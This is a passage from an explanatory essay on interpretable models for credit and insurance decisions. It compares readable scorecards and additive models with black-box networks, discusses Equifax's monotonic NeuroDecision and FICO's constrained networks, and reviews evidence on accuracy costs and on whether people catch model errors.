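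The answer also depends on which models count as simple. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as an additive model or a carefully optimised decision tree, and agrees that linear models are often too simple. On one of the seven data tables in *XNNTab* (2025), which proposes a readable network, logistic regression scored 0.358 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a single decision tree scored 0.932, and boosted trees scored 0.974. In Kentucky's data on reoffending, a set of curves also performed much closer to boosted trees than a short point table did.

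A broader comparison also favours the wider definition. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a study by Kruschel and colleagues that compared seven kinds of additive model with five black boxes on 20 datasets. The study concluded that readable models can challenge the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability.

Raw records are a harder case. Nubank's network barely improved on boosted trees until it could also use customers' payments. Rudin contrasts tables that have random outcomes with images that don't. Payment histories fit neither description because they are raw sequences with a random outcome. The randomness may favour a simpler model, but the inputs still aren't a table of meaningful variables. Nobody has shown that a simple model lies close to a network like Nubank's, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one. This is more a limit on Rudin's claim than a counterexample,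 since the claim covers only data with meaningful inputs.

### The work of finding one

A simple model may exist and still be hard to find. Rudin describes the search as minimising

(share of cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

where λ is the price of each extra rule or input. If λ is 0.01, the model gains another rule only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

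A scorecard that gives each of 30 inputs a whole number of points from −10 to 10 has 21³⁰ possible versions, or about 5 × 10³⁹. Specialised software can often find the best one, or nearly the best, within minutes if there aren't too many inputs. Without such software, one of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. It also found no stable ranking of the methods on yes-or-no predictions, so an analyst may have to try several.

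Someone must also decide what "readable" means for the people who will use the model, and prepare inputs that make sense to them. Rudin acknowledges that many organisations have no analysts trained to do this, but considers the effort small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes decision.

The effort can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes from messy records, some from the 1880s and 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the logistic regressions, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. A benchmark on a fixed dataset can't measure this benefit.

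Rudin proposes that regulators forbid a black box in some high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the same task. It would be easier to enforce, since nobody would have to prove that no equally accurate readable model exists, but a company could still comply by building a poor readable model.

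### Do people catch more errors when they can read the model?

A readable model helps only if people use what they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this, in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the formula, a linear regression with two or eight inputs.

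People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict than people who saw an eight-input black box. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The result held up in a second experiment with lower prices.

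The researchers suspected information overload. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those shown its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note saying an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

A lender could use both remedies. Loan officers could record their own view of an application before seeing the score, and the software could flag unusual applicants.

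The participants in these experiments were laypeople making quick estimates. A validator with a week to study the formula might well ask why a third bathroom is worth as much as a second, but the experiments didn't test that. The results weaken the case for showing a formula to everyone who uses a score more than they weaken the case for giving it to an auditor.

### A network without negative paths

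Some companies have tried to keep the deep network but make part of its behaviour predictable. A monotonic constraint, for example, lets an increase in a given input move the score in only one direction. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), which studies these constraints in boosted trees, gives the example that a higher debt-to-income ratio should always mean a higher risk of default.

Equifax's *Explainable AI in Practice* explains how the credit bureau builds the rule into NeuroDecision, its patented type of network. A path leads from an input, through one unit in each hidden layer, to the output. The effect of the path has the sign of

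aᵢⱼ × bⱼₖ × cₖ

where aᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to unit j in the first hidden layer, bⱼₖ is the weight from there to unit k in the second, and cₖ is the weight from unit k to the output. The slope of the score on an input is the sum of these products over all its paths, each multiplied by the slopes of the units along the way. The units never slope downwards. If no product is negative, the score can't fall when the input rises.

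In the lending example with one hidden unit, credit use has two paths to the predicted risk. The direct path has a weight of 2.0, and the path through the unit, max(0, m + u − 1.5), has a weight of 1 × −2.5 = −2.5. Missed payments also have a path through the unit with a weight of −2.5. More debt and more missed payments should never lower the risk, so the constraint forbids this unit. Equifax's training method penalizes negative paths, which would push the −2.5 towards zero. At zero, the model is the original scorecard again, and our applicant's risk rises from 20.6% back to 35.4%.

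The network can still learn other combinations. It could add 0.5 × max(0, m + u − 1.5), so that missed payments and heavy credit use together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. It could also use negative weights in pairs, as in −2.0 × max(0, 1.5 − m − u). The weights along each path multiply to −1 × −2.0 = +2.0, so the risk still rises with missed payments and credit use, but more slowly once m + u exceeds 1.5.

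A ban on negative paths is stricter than it needs to be. If the unit's weight were −1.0 instead of −2.5, the direct paths would outweigh the negative ones, and the risk would still rise with both inputs, by at least 0.2 in log-odds per missed payment. The ban excludes that model too, and excluding such models can reduce accuracy.

In return, validators regain the sign check they lose with an ordinary network. A network with 30 inputs and two layers of 20 units has 12,000 paths, and a computer can check them all in an instant. If none is negative, the result holds for every possible applicant, not just those the validator tested.

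The constraint gives borrowers more dependable reason codes. Each input has the same best value for everyone, at one end of its range, so improving a stated factor can never lower the score. However, the points lost on each factor may still not add up to the gap from the best score. With the extra term 0.5 × max(0, m + u − 1.5), our applicant would lose 1.75 on credit use, 1.35 on the missed payment and 0.60 on length of residence, a total of 3.70, although the gap is only 3.55. The order of the reasons would also still depend on the method.

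For some inputs, risk falls over part of the range and rises over the rest, so no single direction is right. Equifax found that British borrowers who used about 10% of their credit card limit defaulted least, and those who used none of it defaulted more often. It therefore splits the input into two, one for use up to 10% and one for use above it, and constrains each separately. People have to make such choices for every input, and a wrong one would prevent the network from learning a real pattern.

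### What the constraint costs

Most of the evidence comes from Equifax, which has a product to sell. Its most closely supervised test took place in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme for companies to try out financial technology, with the Bank of Spain as supervisor. Equifax used three years of data on pre-approved consumer loans from the bank Sabadell to predict default within 12 months. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) reports how much each model improved on logistic regression on data from a later period.

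| Model | Improvement on logistic regression |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 3.5% |
| Boosted trees with monotonic constraints | 2.6% |
| NeuroDecision | 2.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 1.3% |

The slides don't name the measure behind these percentages, but the ranking is still informative. The constraint didn't reduce the network's gain. It reduced the boosted trees' gain by about a quarter, but they still did better than NeuroDecision. A lender that only wants reliable signs may therefore have no reason to use a network.

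Equifax also estimated that NeuroDecision would cut the refusal rate by 25% while staying within the bank's risk limits. Equifax doesn't give the original rate, so the number of people who would benefit is unclear. The models without constraints sometimes gave people better scores for spending more days in default. According to Equifax, the Bank of Spain concluded that constrained models can benefit lenders because they are about as explainable as logistic regression.

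An earlier British test was less favourable. Equifax compared its networks with working scorecards on 88,000 records of prime borrowers and 61,000 of subprime borrowers, who have weaker credit histories. The table shows the Gini coefficient (twice the AUC minus 1, as a percentage) for loans from a later period.

| Model | Prime | Subprime |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scorecard | 55.80 | 32.86 |
| Ordinary neural network | 55.40 | 31.05 |
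| NeuroDecision, final version | 56.56 | 30.92 |

For prime borrowers, NeuroDecision's AUC was less than 0.004 higher than the scorecard's, and the model started from 46 inputs where the scorecard had 19. For subprime borrowers, its AUC was about 0.01 lower than the scorecard's on loans from a later period, but Equifax warns that those results may be unreliable. NeuroDecision beat the subprime scorecard on held-out loans from the original period.

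In the subprime test, the ordinary network did slightly better than NeuroDecision. This conflicts with a later claim by McBurnett and colleagues, also at Equifax, who wrote in 2021 that ordinary networks had done worse than NeuroDecision in every test the company had run on later data.

Their own comparison with boosted trees is more encouraging. On 45,000 customers of a European lender, NeuroDecision had a Gini coefficient of 0.421 with 30 inputs, and XGBoost had 0.424 with 80. The constraint evidently reduces accuracy only slightly on many credit datasets, but the gain over a good scorecard can be small too.

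### One curve for each input

An additive model limits how inputs can combine instead of which way they can push. For the lending example, it has the form

z = β₀ + f₁(m) + f₂(u) + f₃(y)

where each f is a curve that training can bend freely. An explainable boosting machine builds the curves from small decision trees. It takes the inputs in turn, fits a tiny tree to the remaining errors using that input alone, and adds a fraction of the result to that input's curve. After thousands of rounds, the many trees for each input add up to one curve. A neural additive model uses a small deep network for each input and adds up their outputs.

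An auditor can check each small network without reading its weights, which may number in the thousands. Each network takes only one input, so a plot of its output over that input's whole range shows everything it does. The curve is the same for every applicant, unlike LocalGLMnet's coefficients, which change with the applicant's other inputs. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) points out that such curves are the model itself, whereas SHAP values only summarise a model.

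Reason codes work as they do for a scorecard, and the losses add up exactly. The curves can still bend in unwelcome ways, but a validator will see the bend and can ask the developers to flatten it.

A purely additive model can't contain the unit from our example, because the unit combines two inputs. But many additive models also include a few functions of two inputs, and one of these could reproduce the unit. The documentation would then include a table like this one, which shows what the unit adds to the log-odds of default.

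| | 30% of credit used | 50% used | 80% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One missed payment | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Two missed payments | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.25 |

Any validator would notice that the risk falls where it should rise. With 30 inputs there are hundreds of possible pairs, so the model stays readable only if the developers keep just a few.

Results on the French motor claims suggest that interactions between pairs of inputs matter for accuracy. A generalised additive model without these interactions achieved 28% of Tab-TRM's improvement on the GLM, while the pairwise interaction network achieved 85%. The network had nine inputs and therefore at most 36 pairs, which a patient reviewer could check one by one. An insurer that insisted on functions people can plot would give up roughly the remaining 15% of the improvement.

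### Networks that find inputs for a scorecard

A lender can also use a network to find useful combinations of inputs, then add up those combinations as a scorecard does. FICO, which sells credit scores and has applied for patents on its method, is developing a version of this. *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (Nalborski, 2025) describes a network in which each hidden unit takes only two or three named inputs and the final layer is a weighted sum of the units.

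FICO classifies each input to a unit as low, typical or high. A unit with two inputs therefore has nine states, and staff can write a reason for each in advance, such as many large debts in collection and a short credit history. A unit with six inputs would have 729 states, too many to describe.

Training also pushes each score to depend mostly on a few units, because lenders usually give no more than three or four reasons. In one of Nalborski's examples, six units contribute 1.2, 2.3, 0.2, −0.9, −3.2 and 0.1. Ignoring signs, the three largest make up 85% of the total, and the lender looks up the written reasons for those three.

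This restores reasons in words, and they come from the model instead of a separate explanation method, but it doesn't restore signs. FICO's design would allow the unit in our example because it has two named inputs. The unit could be labeled "many missed payments and high credit use" and still lower the predicted risk. Nalborski describes no rule against this, so a lender would have to add a monotonic constraint to prevent it. Nalborski also gives no accuracy figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the limits on units reduce accuracy.

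*XNNTab* reports results for a related design. It trains an ordinary network, then uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first one's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Software then looks for a rule that describes each feature in terms of the original inputs, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. Across seven tables, the design's average score was 0.809, compared with 0.806 for an ordinary network and 0.827 for boosted trees. Making the network readable did not lower its average score, but boosted trees scored higher on six of the seven tables. The rules also need checking, because a rule may describe a feature only approximately.

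### When the inputs have no names

All of these designs depend on named inputs. A monotonic constraint requires someone to say whether higher or lower values are worse, and nobody can say that about the 117th number in a network's summary of a customer. An additive model would draw a clear curve for that number, but the horizontal axis would have no meaning, and FICO's staff could not write a reason based on it.

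One alternative is to show which past cases a prediction relies on. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last step of a tabular foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. If three past borrowers had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, the predicted risk would be 70%. On 55 datasets, the modified model's accuracy was about 82.9%, within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable opaque version.

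In principle, a network for payment histories could work the same way. A validator could then check whether the past customers with the largest weights resembled the applicant. But the network would still measure similarity using unlabeled numbers, and a refused borrower could do little after learning that three other customers had similar accounts. McBurnett and colleagues maintain that lenders are not allowed to use other consumers' data in their explanations.

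A more practical option may be to put named forecasts like Slope's into a monotonic or additive model instead of boosted trees, so that a validator could check the direction of each effect. The forecasting network would still be opaque, and it is unknown how much of Slope's gain would remain.
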